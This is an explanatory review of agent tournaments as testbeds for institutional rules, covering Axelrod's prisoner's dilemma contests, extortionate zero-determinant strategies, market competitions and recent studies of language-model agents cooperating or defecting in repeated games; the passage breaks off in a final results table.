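# Tournaments as testbeds for institutional rules among self-interested AI agents

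## What a tournament of self-interested agents is and how rules enter it

A tournament of self-interested agents is a contest in which many computer programs play the same game against one another, under the same rules, and are ranked by the payoffs they collect. In the best-known early example, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a contest among programs submitted by game theorists. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the results and presented the contest as a way to learn how to play a simple game of cooperation and betrayal well. Researchers have since run similar contests in artificial markets, in negotiation and in the board game Diplomacy, and many recent entrants run on large language models. These contests appeal to researchers partly because an organiser can change a rule and watch how selfish players respond, at little cost and with no harm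 to anyone.

### Agents, self-interest and rules

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in a game or other environment. A programmer may write its decision rule by hand in a few lines of code, or a learning algorithm may produce the rule by trial and error. An agent built on a language model sends the model a description of the situation and acts on the reply.

An agent is called self-interested if the organiser scores it on its own payoff, or instructs it to maximise that payoff, regardless of the group's total. The term implies nothing about the agent's motives. Axelrod told his contestants to collect as many points as they could across all their matches. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reviewed the descriptions of the programs and concluded that most contestants had instead built theirs to beat whichever opponent they were facing. Language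 models do not always follow such instructions either. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points, but in most of the one-round games the oldest model, GPT-4o, gave up points to help the other player about half the time.

An institutional rule sets what agents may do (a price cap), what they learn about one another (a public record of broken promises), or what follows from an action (a fine for late delivery). The field is the set of programs taking part in a tournament and each program's share of the agents. Nine copies of one program and one copy of another therefore make a different field from five copies of each.

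In most tournaments, an agent's score depends on which other agents take part, unlike in a single-agent benchmark such as a set of exam questions. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in games of this kind researchers can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of other agents. Such tests are still rare. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found two benchmarks for multi-agent systems among the hundreds on the public leaderboards they checked. An open-ended simulation also puts many agents together, but the researcher sets the starting conditions and then observes, usually without a common score or a winner. In a trial with real stakes, somebody outside the experiment bears the losses. Tournament points are worth nothing elsewhere, so a contest can be repeated without such losses, but it is unclear how well its results predict behaviour when money is at risk.

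### The games the agents play

Axelrod's contestants played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs he used, with the row player's points first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 point by defecting and none by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect, and each earns 1 point when both could have earned 3. A game in which each player gains by defecting, although all would do better if all cooperated, is called a social dilemma.

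Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If both players defect, one who switches to cooperation drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its score from 3 to 5 by defecting.

Real players do not always end up defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in 1950, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. When the same two players play repeatedly, the game is called the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and each player can reward or punish what the other did earlier. Whether this helps a rational player depends on whether the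 rules let both players know which round is the last. If they do know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, because no later round can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Now suppose that nobody knows which round is the last, and that after each round there is a probability *p* of another. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects a total of 3/(1 − *p*) points. A player who defects immediately gets 5 points and then 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least one half. A rule about what the players know has then made cooperation an equilibrium without changing the payoff table,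 although constant defection remains an equilibrium too.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues used, the payoffs work as if each player had 1 unit and could keep it or put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half and is then split equally among the three. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 1.5. If one player keeps the unit while the other two contribute, that player ends with 2 and the others with 1 each. A contributed unit returns only half a unit to the contributor, so each player does better by keeping it, whatever the others do, and a group of selfish players ends with 1 each.

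A double auction is a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. If a buyer will pay up to 10 and a seller will accept as little as 6, any price in between leaves both better off, but they conflict over how to divide the gain of 4. Whoever runs the market sets its institutional rules: which offers to match, when to match them, what price to set and how much to charge.

### How organisers run and score a contest

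In a round robin, each agent plays every other agent the same number of times. Axelrod also paired each program with a copy of itself and with a program that chose at random. Matches in his first tournament lasted 200 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

How a tournament is scored matters as much as how contestants are paired. A program that always defects can never lose a match in the prisoner's dilemma, since in every round it earns either 5 points to the opponent's 0 or 1 point to the opponent's 1. If the organiser counts wins, as most sports do, this program looks very strong. Axelrod counted total points, and by that measure it can easily fall behind programs that never win a match but score 600 points each when they play one another. Rapoport and colleagues treat the format, the criterion for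 success and the population of contestants as separate design decisions, any of which may explain why a program won.

An ordinary round robin gives each entrant equal weight, however badly it plays. Replicator dynamics instead adjusts each strategy's share of the field according to its score. Using the payoffs from every pairing, it increases the share of strategies that score above the field's average and reduces the share of those below it. In a common version, the new share is the old share multiplied by the strategy's score and divided by the average score. Suppose half of a field always cooperates and half always defects, in single rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. Cooperators average 1.5 points, defectors 3, and the field 2.25. After one step the cooperators' share falls from a half to a third, and after two steps to about 18 percent. The average payoff also falls towards 1, because defectors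 have fewer cooperators to exploit.

The organiser can do this from the table of results, without running new matches. Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps on their six models to represent users switching to whichever model does best. In one public goods game in which the players could also agree on payments, Qwen-30B ranked second when all six models had equal shares and second from last at the end. The calculation can only change the shares of strategies already in the field, so it cannot produce a new strategy that somebody might write in response.

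If entrants can practise against the opponents they will later face, a high score may mean only that they have learned those opponents' habits. The held-out scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) therefore place agents in an environment they could explore freely in training, but with a background population of players they have never met. A scenario tests whether the agents' way of cooperating survives a few strangers when they are in the majority, and can test whether a newcomer picks up the existing conventions when they are in the minority.

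The Concordia Contest of 2024 applied this approach to language models and hid more from entrants. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios, the organisers scored those agents on unseen ones, and the top five then played one another. Entrants supplied only the code around the language model, such as its memory, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. The organisers also chose scenarios in which an agent does well only by finding gains it can share with others. The contest therefore tests skill at cooperating more than whether selfish agents would choose to cooperate when they could gain from betrayal.

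### Three ways in which a rule enters

A tournament's organiser can fix a rule or change it between editions, or the entrants can propose it. A contest can reveal different things about the rule in each case. In a hypothetical computerised double auction with ten trading agents, the market starts to charge each side half a unit for every completed trade.

Suppose first that the organiser fixes the fee for the whole contest. The results show how agents behave under it and which still make money. A buyer who values an item at 10 and a seller who will part with it for 9.5 should no longer trade, since the fees exceed their joint gain. But a low volume of trade would not show that the fee was to blame, because the agents might have traded just as little without it. To find out, the organiser can run the same ten agents again with no fee. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the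 fee on those agents, though not necessarily on agents designed with the fee in mind. Language models make such comparisons easier. As Tewolde and colleagues note, a hand-written or trained agent is built for one particular set of rules, so it is hard to define "the same" agent under another set, whereas a language model can read a description of the new rules and keep playing.

Alternatively, the organiser runs one edition without the fee, then announces the fee and invites entries for a second. This gives entrants time to adapt, and how they adapt is often what a rule-maker most needs to see. But much else changes between editions. Axelrod's second tournament replaced the known length of 200 rounds with lengths that the players did not know. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recount in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that the number of entries also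 rose from 14 to 63, and that the new entrants had read Axelrod's analysis of the first contest. The two rankings alone therefore cannot show the effect of the unknown length.

Comparing one edition of a tournament with the next can be badly misleading, as the supply chain game of the Trading Agent Competition shows. In this game, agents buy components, assemble computers and sell them. During the 2003 edition, most agents learned to order huge quantities on the first day, before they knew anything about demand. For 2004 the organisers changed several rules to discourage this, including adding a storage charge, which they raised fivefold when the early orders continued. First-day orders were still 14 percent higher than in 2003, excluding games in which one agent blocked the others' purchases. This comparison alone would suggest that the charge failed to reduce early orders or even increased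 them.

Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, then tested the charge directly. They filled the game with versions of a single agent that differed only in how much they ordered on the first day, and looked for combinations in which no agent would gain much by switching to another version. They repeated this at five levels of storage cost, across 2,670 games. Higher costs reduced early buying, but by less than the organisers had hoped, and heavy early orders remained a rational response to the 2004 rules. This method gave a cleaner answer, but for a much narrower field, in which agents could adjust only one quantity and could not devise new strategies.

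Finally, the entrants can write the rules. In the fee example, the contestants would be rival market operators, each free to set its own fee, and traders could leave for a cheaper market. In the CAT tournament, which ran from 2007 to 2011, the organisers supplied the traders and entrants competed by setting matching rules and fees, according to the organisers' page at King's College London. Such a contest can show which fees operators choose and whether traders tolerate them. It is a poor guide to the effect of the fee alone, since a market that charges a lot and keeps its traders may simply be better at matching them.

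It also matters whether those who write a rule are bound by it. CAT operators wrote rules for other people's traders and profited from the fees. Tewolde and colleagues had each language model propose a scheme for the group, either a contract on payments between the players or a plan for a third party that would act for any player who delegated to it. The models voted, with ties broken at random, and then all played under the winning proposal. A model that proposed a generous fee for itself would therefore have needed votes from the models that would pay it.

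## Axelrod's tournaments and why a winner depends on its opponents

### The two tournaments

Axelrod's first tournament had 14 entries, plus a program that chose its moves at random. The winner was Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, and a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi came second with 500.

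Tit for Tat cannot win a match, because it defects only in the round after its opponent has defected and so finishes either level or 5 points behind. It won the tournament because it reached high joint scores with many different opponents, while more aggressive programs often lowered each other's scores towards 200 points.

Axelrod called the top eight programs nice, meaning that they were never the first to defect, but at least one of them was nice only until the closing rounds. In the score table that Rapoport and colleagues reprint, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 600 points to Tit for Tat's 595 when the two played each other. A program that cooperated for 198 rounds and defected in the last two would produce exactly these scores, and contestants knew that matches lasted 200 rounds.

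Nice programs earned about 600 points from one another, so their order depended mainly on their scores against the other programs. Two lower-ranked programs, Downing and Graaskamp, affected that order so much that Axelrod called them kingmakers. Tit for Tat earned 597 points against Graaskamp, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program earned 310. Without Graaskamp, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have a total score 226 points higher than Tit for Tat's.

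The tournament's format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues used the same scores to compute the results for all 756,756 ways of splitting the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for Tat won only 11 percent of these contests, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 percent. The finalists were usually nice programs, and a 5-point loss can decide the result among such programs.

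*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that Tit for Tat also won the second tournament, in which 62 entries and the random program played matches of unknown length. Axelrod announced that each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which gives a median length of 200 rounds. In practice, he drew five lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair.

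Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to five properties. It is nice, which keeps it out of unnecessary conflict. It retaliates at once, so opponents gain little by persisting in defection. It forgives, returning to cooperation as soon as the opponent does. It is not envious, since it never tries to outscore its opponent. It is simple enough for an opponent to work out that cooperation is the best reply.

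Axelrod also checked whether Tit for Tat had won only because of the opponents it happened to face. Five "representative" programs accounted for almost all the variation in the entrants' scores, so he recalculated the results as if one of the five had been five times as common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tit for Tat came first in all but one of these hypothetical tournaments. The check was useful, but it only changed the proportions of programs already submitted.

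### When cooperation can last

Cooperation can last only if another round is likely enough, and the probability required depends on the payoffs and on how players punish defection. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5 points here), *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), *P* the payoff for mutual defection (1) and *S* the payoff for cooperating against a defector (0). Let *p* be the probability of another round.

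The threshold of one half found earlier applies to players who cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. For payoffs in general, cooperating against it is at least as good as defecting when

*p* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The numerator is the gain from a single betrayal. If the gain is larger or the punishment milder, the players need a longer expected future for cooperation to be worthwhile.

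Tit for Tat punishes more mildly, because it returns to cooperation when its opponent does. This gives a selfish opponent another option: defect, accept the retaliation while cooperating, then defect again. The opponent earns *T*, *S*, *T*, *S* and so on, an expected total of (*T* + *pS*)/(1 − *p*²). Permanent cooperation is at least as good when *R*(1 + *p*) ≥ *T* + *pS*, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

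With Axelrod's payoffs, the probability of another round must be at least two thirds for constant cooperation to be a selfish player's best response to Tit for Tat. If the probability is 0.6, constant cooperation earns an expected 7.5 points, constant defection 6.5, and alternating between defection and cooperation about 7.8, so the player should alternate. Against grim trigger, which defects forever after one defection, the same player should cooperate. A rule that sets the probability at 0.6 can therefore sustain cooperation among agents that never forgive but fail among agents that forgive after one round.

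The second tournament's announced rule put *p* at about 0.997, far above both thresholds. But exceeding the thresholds means only that cooperation can be an equilibrium alongside constant defection. The folk theorems of game theory show that repeated games also have equilibria with many intermediate levels of cooperation. The equilibrium a group of agents reaches depends on the strategies they start with.

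Replicator dynamics, the calculation in which above-average strategies gain share, shows how a strategy's success depends on its opponents. For example, a field might contain only Tit for Tat and a program that always defects, playing ten-round matches. The row program's total is listed first.

| | Tit for Tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Always defect** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

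If Tit for Tat makes up a share *x* of the field, it averages 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*), or 9 + 21*x*. The defector averages 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*), or 10 + 4*x*. Tit for Tat does better when 17*x* > 1, so its share grows once it passes 1/17, or about 6 percent. Tit for Tat dies out if it starts at 5 percent, but if it starts at 10 percent, it rises to 10.6 percent after one step, then grows faster and passes half of the field at the thirteenth step. A small cluster of reciprocators can therefore take over a population of defectors if its members meet one another often enough.

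That result holds only for this two-program field. If the players know that the match has ten rounds, somebody could enter a version of Tit for Tat that always defects in the tenth. Against ordinary Tit for Tat, the new version earns 32 points, while ordinary Tit for Tat earns 30. Against the new version, it earns 28, while ordinary Tit for Tat earns 27. The two do equally well against constant defection. The new version would therefore displace the original, and a version that also defected in the ninth round could then displace the new one. Hiding the length of the match removes this way of undermining cooperation.

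### Rerunning the second tournament

Nobody has found the code for the first tournament, but the Fortran programs from the second survive. Knight and colleagues changed them as little as possible to make them run on modern computers, then played the whole tournament 25,000 times. The repetitions matter because some programs make random choices, and Axelrod's published ranking came from a single set of matches.

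Tit for Tat came first in about 63 percent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's program, which placed third in 1980, won about 31 percent. It plays much like Tit for Tat but has ways to escape a cycle of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems random or mostly hostile. With different random draws, Axelrod might well have presented Borufsen's more complicated program as the model of effective play.

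Most programs finished within three places of their original rank. Among the leaders, Champion, a program named after its author, fell furthest, from second to twelfth. Champion decides whether to forgive a defection partly by counting how often its opponent has cooperated. Knight and colleagues found that the code did not reset this count at the start of each match, so it could carry over from one opponent to the next. They fixed the bug before running their tournament. They do not know whether it affected the 1980 result, since it would have done no harm if Axelrod had run each match separately.

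In the reruns, programs cooperated in 75 percent of moves on average, and only those near the bottom of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won before, and many had designed programs that resembled it or worked well with it.

Knight and colleagues then tested how a few more entrants would have changed the result. They took 209 strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library, and added every possible set of one, two, three or four to the original field, which made almost 79 million tournaments. Tit for Tat won 85 percent of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four. Even with four newcomers, the winner was one of the original programs about 98 percent of the time.

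The 63 and 85 percent figures for Tit for Tat measure different things, so they don't show that the extra entrant raised its chances of winning. The 63 percent is how often it won under different random draws. For the enlarged tournaments, Knight and colleagues used scores from 250 repetitions of each match, which smooth out much of that luck. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a few newcomers rarely change the outcome when more than 60 opponents already suit the winner.

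Small errors changed the outcome much more. In a noisy tournament, a program's intended move sometimes flips by accident. When two Tit for Tat programs play each other and one defects by mistake, the other copies it in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident, which may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. In a long enough match, the pair spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points, the same as two programs that choose at random. The average falls to this level however rare the errors are, but rarer errors make it take longer.

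If each move has a 1 percent chance of error, two programs playing 151 rounds make about three errors between them. Knight and colleagues found that this was enough to reduce average cooperation from 75 to 65 percent and change the ranking. Borufsen's program fell to tenth but still finished ahead of Tit for Tat. The new winner cooperated 61 percent of the time, a little less than the average program. Knight and colleagues point out that the test is somewhat unfair to the original contestants, who would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

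The largest tournament combined the original entries with the whole library, 272 strategies in total. Borufsen's program was the best of the originals, in 16th place. Eleven of the top 16 were trained strategies, whose settings an optimisation algorithm had adjusted to raise their scores. The leaders cooperated with one another but exploited weaker programs. Tit for Tat never exploits an opponent, so it earns 3 points a round against one that cooperates unconditionally, while a defector would earn 5.

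Some of the old programs did better when Knight and colleagues added errors to this larger field. The best original entry came fifth with a 1 percent error rate and third with 5 percent. Its extra complexity had helped little against the predictable cooperators of 1980, but it was useful against varied opponents that sometimes made mistakes.

### Strategies that fix the ratio of scores

Tit for Tat guarantees that both players score about the same. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a simple strategy can guarantee its user a larger share, which most researchers had assumed was impossible for three decades after Axelrod's contests. They described a family of strategies that impose a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. They called these zero-determinant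 strategies because each one makes a certain determinant in the calculation equal to zero.

These strategies need to remember only the previous round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round. The table shows how one of them, Extort-2, works. "Surplus" means points above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The third column is the new probability minus the strategy's previous move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

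| Previous round | Probability that Extort-2 now cooperates | Change | Extort-2's surplus minus twice the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 8/9 | −1/9 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Only Extort-2 cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 − 8 = −9 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 1/3 | +1/3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a very long match the changes must average out to zero, because the rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. Every number in the last column is 18 times the change beside it, so the last column must average out to zero too. Extort-2's average surplus is therefore exactly twice its opponent's. This holds whatever the opponent does, because its choices affect only how often each row occurs.

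The opponent still controls the size of both surpluses. If it always defects, both players earn 1 point a round. If it always cooperates, it earns 2.25 and Extort-2 earns 3.5. An opponent that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will therefore tend towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated this with a harsher strategy, which claims five times the opponent's surplus. The opponent made small changes that improved its own score, and in all ten runs they plotted, it ended up giving the extortioner the maximum score of about 3.9 points a round while earning about 1.6 itself.

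An opponent that understands the situation might refuse, accepting a low score in the hope that the extortioner will relent. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Refusal can work only if the extortioner can change its strategy in response.

Tit for Tat belongs to the same family, with a multiplier of 1, so neither player comes out ahead. Joss, which came twelfth in Axelrod's first tournament, is also a member, though no one recognised this at the time. Its multiplier is about 1.24. In its match with Tit for Tat, Joss scored 230 points to 225. Constant mutual defection would have given each player 200, so Joss's surplus over that baseline was 1.2 times its opponent's.

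The family also includes generous strategies, which are defined by how far both scores fall from the 3 points of mutual cooperation. One of them, ZDGTFT-2, makes its own shortfall from 3 twice the opponent's. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) recounts that Stewart and Plotkin entered extortionate and generous strategies in a version of Axelrod's tournament in 2012. The generous strategy scored well but won few matches, while Extort-2 won many but scored poorly. Dyson called this contrast extreme in a 2012 online discussion of the results.

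In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) found the same reversal in a field of 204 strategies.

| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained strategy | 1 | 2.94 | 23% |
| ZDGTFT-2 | 31 | 2.72 | 0% |
| Tit for Tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% |
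| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% |

Extort-2 beats most of its opponents but finishes close to last, because many strategies in the field answer its defections with their own and both sides then earn little. The top trained strategies also used extortion, but only against weaker programs, and they cooperated with opponents that would have retaliated. Press and Dyson's theorem holds in all of these matches, but it only guarantees Extort-2 a large share of the surplus, which adds little to its tournament score when the surplus is close to zero.

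Extortion has a further problem when successful strategies become more common. If two copies of Extort-2 meet, each one's surplus must be twice the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, conclude that extortioners therefore do badly in a single population, but have better prospects when their opponents belong to a separate population, because they then never play each other. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, identify another exception: strategies that can recognise their own kind can cooperate among themselves and exploit everybody else.

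Generous strategies do not have this weakness, because they settle into mutual cooperation when they play each other. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that generous strategies in evolving populations resisted replacement by other strategies and could replace uncooperative zero-determinant ones, except when the population was very small. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 entries to Axelrod's second tournament, the generous strategy ZDGTFT-2 came first, Borufsen's program second and Tit for Tat fourth.

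### Which of Axelrod's lessons hold up

Knight wrote when announcing the reproduction online that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake." This is right about Tit for Tat's ranking. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all the settings they tried. But Axelrod's advice included several claims, and some have held up better than others.

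Reciprocity has the strongest support. The top performers in the 272-strategy tournament responded to defection and cooperated with other strong strategies, although they were trained only to score well. The right amount of forgiveness varies. Glynatsi and colleagues recommend quick retaliation in short matches and more generosity where errors are common, because responding immediately to every defection can turn one accident into a long series of retaliations.

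Niceness works under narrower conditions. Glynatsi and colleagues advise against defecting first when there is no noise or when matches are long. In a short match with a known end, a selfish player can often gain by defecting late, as the ten-round example showed. So for a rule designer, the length of the relationship and what agents know about it matter at least as much as the agents' initial goodwill.

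Axelrod's warning against envy needs a larger correction. Strategies that try to outscore every opponent, such as Extort-2 and constant defection, do finish near the bottom. But Glynatsi and colleagues found that successful strategies are "a little envious", and the trained winners gained part of their advantage by taking more from opponents that did not resist. Tit for Tat lost little by never exploiting anyone in 1980, since few of the programs it faced could have been exploited safely.

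Later results have largely undermined the case for simple strategies. In the 2004 and 2005 anniversary contests, Tit for Tat came 14th of 50 in the event closest to Axelrod's original, and more elaborate programs led. The trained strategies have weakened the case further. People find it hard to write a complicated strategy that does well against many kinds of opponent, and Knight and colleagues (2024) suggest that researchers mistook this difficulty for a weakness of complicated strategies themselves.

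## Language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Tit for Tat plays the same way whatever the organiser calls the game, because it follows a rule set out in a few lines of code. An agent built on a language model receives the payoffs, its goal and the history of the match as text, and uses them to choose each move. Two descriptions of the same game can therefore lead it to play differently. The model's training data probably also included discussions of the game, since people have been writing about Axelrod's tournaments for more than forty years. If the agent cooperates first and retaliates against defection, it may have worked out that this scores well under the rules in its prompt, or it may be repeating well-known advice.

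### Tournaments against classical strategies

Some early models were very forgiving. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had three models play 100-round games against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated when the opponent defected less than 30 percent of the time. Llama 3, however, was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in evolutionary tournaments. Most tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classical strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. After every round robin, strategies that scored above average gained copies at the expense of the others. In the prompt, the researchers told the models the probability that the match would end after each round and asked them to explain every move. The table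 shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

In the first two tournaments, another round was likely enough to make constant cooperation a selfish player's best reply to both Tit for Tat and grim trigger. In the third, another round was too unlikely for constant cooperation to be the best reply to either strategy. Gemini adjusted to this and grew from 2 copies to 16 in the third tournament, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. When matches were long, GPT-4o mini finished with 3 copies and Gemini with 2. A classical program that estimated which simple strategy its opponent was using won with 7 copies.

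Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the cooperation rates, which are based on many moves, are more reliable than the final rankings. In another tournament they added Claude 3 Haiku, which cooperated 63 percent of the time right after an opponent exploited it. In the same situation, GPT-4o mini cooperated 47 percent of the time and Gemini 9 percent.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) set language models against 240 classical strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. The researchers ran each pairing 20 times and named the game in the prompt. They conclude that the models were nice, retaliated, forgave, and matched or beat the best classical strategies.

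The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Singh and colleagues do not name the models, and they emphasise wins and score margins, which also make constant defection look strong. Some of their figures don't fit the stated payoffs. A player that cooperates in 81 percent of rounds can average at most about 3.4 points a round, but they report 4.25. They also compared how quickly the models and ten human participants adapted when an opponent changed strategy, but describe the models as faster in one part of the paper and slower in another.

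### The strategies behind the moves

A record of moves shows only how a model played against the opponents it met. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, instead asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, repeating each question 50 times. They used Axelrod's payoffs in the prompt but labelled the actions L and R and did not name the game.

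All five models usually cooperated at first and kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, but they responded differently to defection. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. GPT-4o played grim trigger. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. GPT-5 fell between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift. Llama 3.3 resembled Tit for Tat but forgave about a quarter of defections.

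Pal and colleagues then told the models that the game had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent chance of ending after each round. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations as the chance rose. Claude kept playing Forgiver, and Llama played grim trigger at every value. Grim trigger remains an equilibrium even when the chance of another round is only one half, so Llama had no reason to change. Against Forgiver, however, an opponent that always defects earns 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Any chance that the game will end makes defection the better choice, because the 5 points come first.

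In games of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected only in the last round. The other four models cooperated throughout, even though defecting in the last round pays more whatever the opponent does. Pal and colleagues also calculated the results of round robins among the five models' strategies under 15 versions of the game. Claude's strategy won 12 of the 15 when each strategy also played a copy of itself. This field suited Forgiver because most of the strategies readily cooperated with it. Against a constant defector, it would have averaged half a point a round.

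Adding one sentence to the prompt often changed play more than altering the rules did. "Maximize your own number of points" moved Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to almost constant defection. An instruction to exploit the other agent as much as possible did the same to all five models, while "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally. Telling a model to maximise its points is close to what many organisers mean by self-interest, but it doesn't always lead to defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise their total score, and those models mostly cooperated in the longer games.

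### Strategies written by models

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked models to write complete strategies instead of choosing individual moves. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*. For each style of prompt, a model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, then converted them into Python programs that played 1,000-round matches. Zúñiga Bolívar used the scores to simulate populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. High-scoring attitudes tended to spread until one took over the whole population.

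When the three attitudes started with equal numbers, cooperation was the most common final outcome for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and a neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. The table shows how often aggression took over when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and the programs made no errors. If the attitudes had scored equally well, aggression would have taken over in 67 percent of runs. The figures for the two older models come from Willis and colleagues.

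| Model | Prompt describes the game openly | Prompt disguises the game | Model criticises and revises its strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 66% | 35% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |

The disguised prompt presented the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. This made aggression take over more often with all four newer models, by 20 to 41 percentage points. That may be because the aggressive programs written for the disguised game scored better. GPT-5.4 Mini's "aggressive" programs almost never cooperated when the game was not disguised, and they earned about 1 point a round, compared with about 2.3 for those it wrote for the disguised game.

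Zúñiga Bolívar assigned the attitudes, so these results measure how well a model writes each kind of strategy and are weak evidence of which kind it would choose. They also depend on a single set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt, and repeating the simulation 500 times doesn't reduce the effect of chance on that set. When the attitudes started with equal shares, errors helped aggressive strategies in every combination. When aggressive strategies started in the majority and the error rate was 10 percent, they took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs.

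### Rivalry between teams

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested the theory that repeated dealings and rivalry between groups increase human cooperation more together than either does alone. Six agents, all running the same small model, played repeated games with neutral names for the actions. In one version there were no teams. In the other two, the agents formed two teams of three and played either only their rivals or both rivals and teammates. Tonini and Galke ran each version five times per model and recorded the cooperation rates.

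| Model | No teams | Teams, rivals only | Teams, rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
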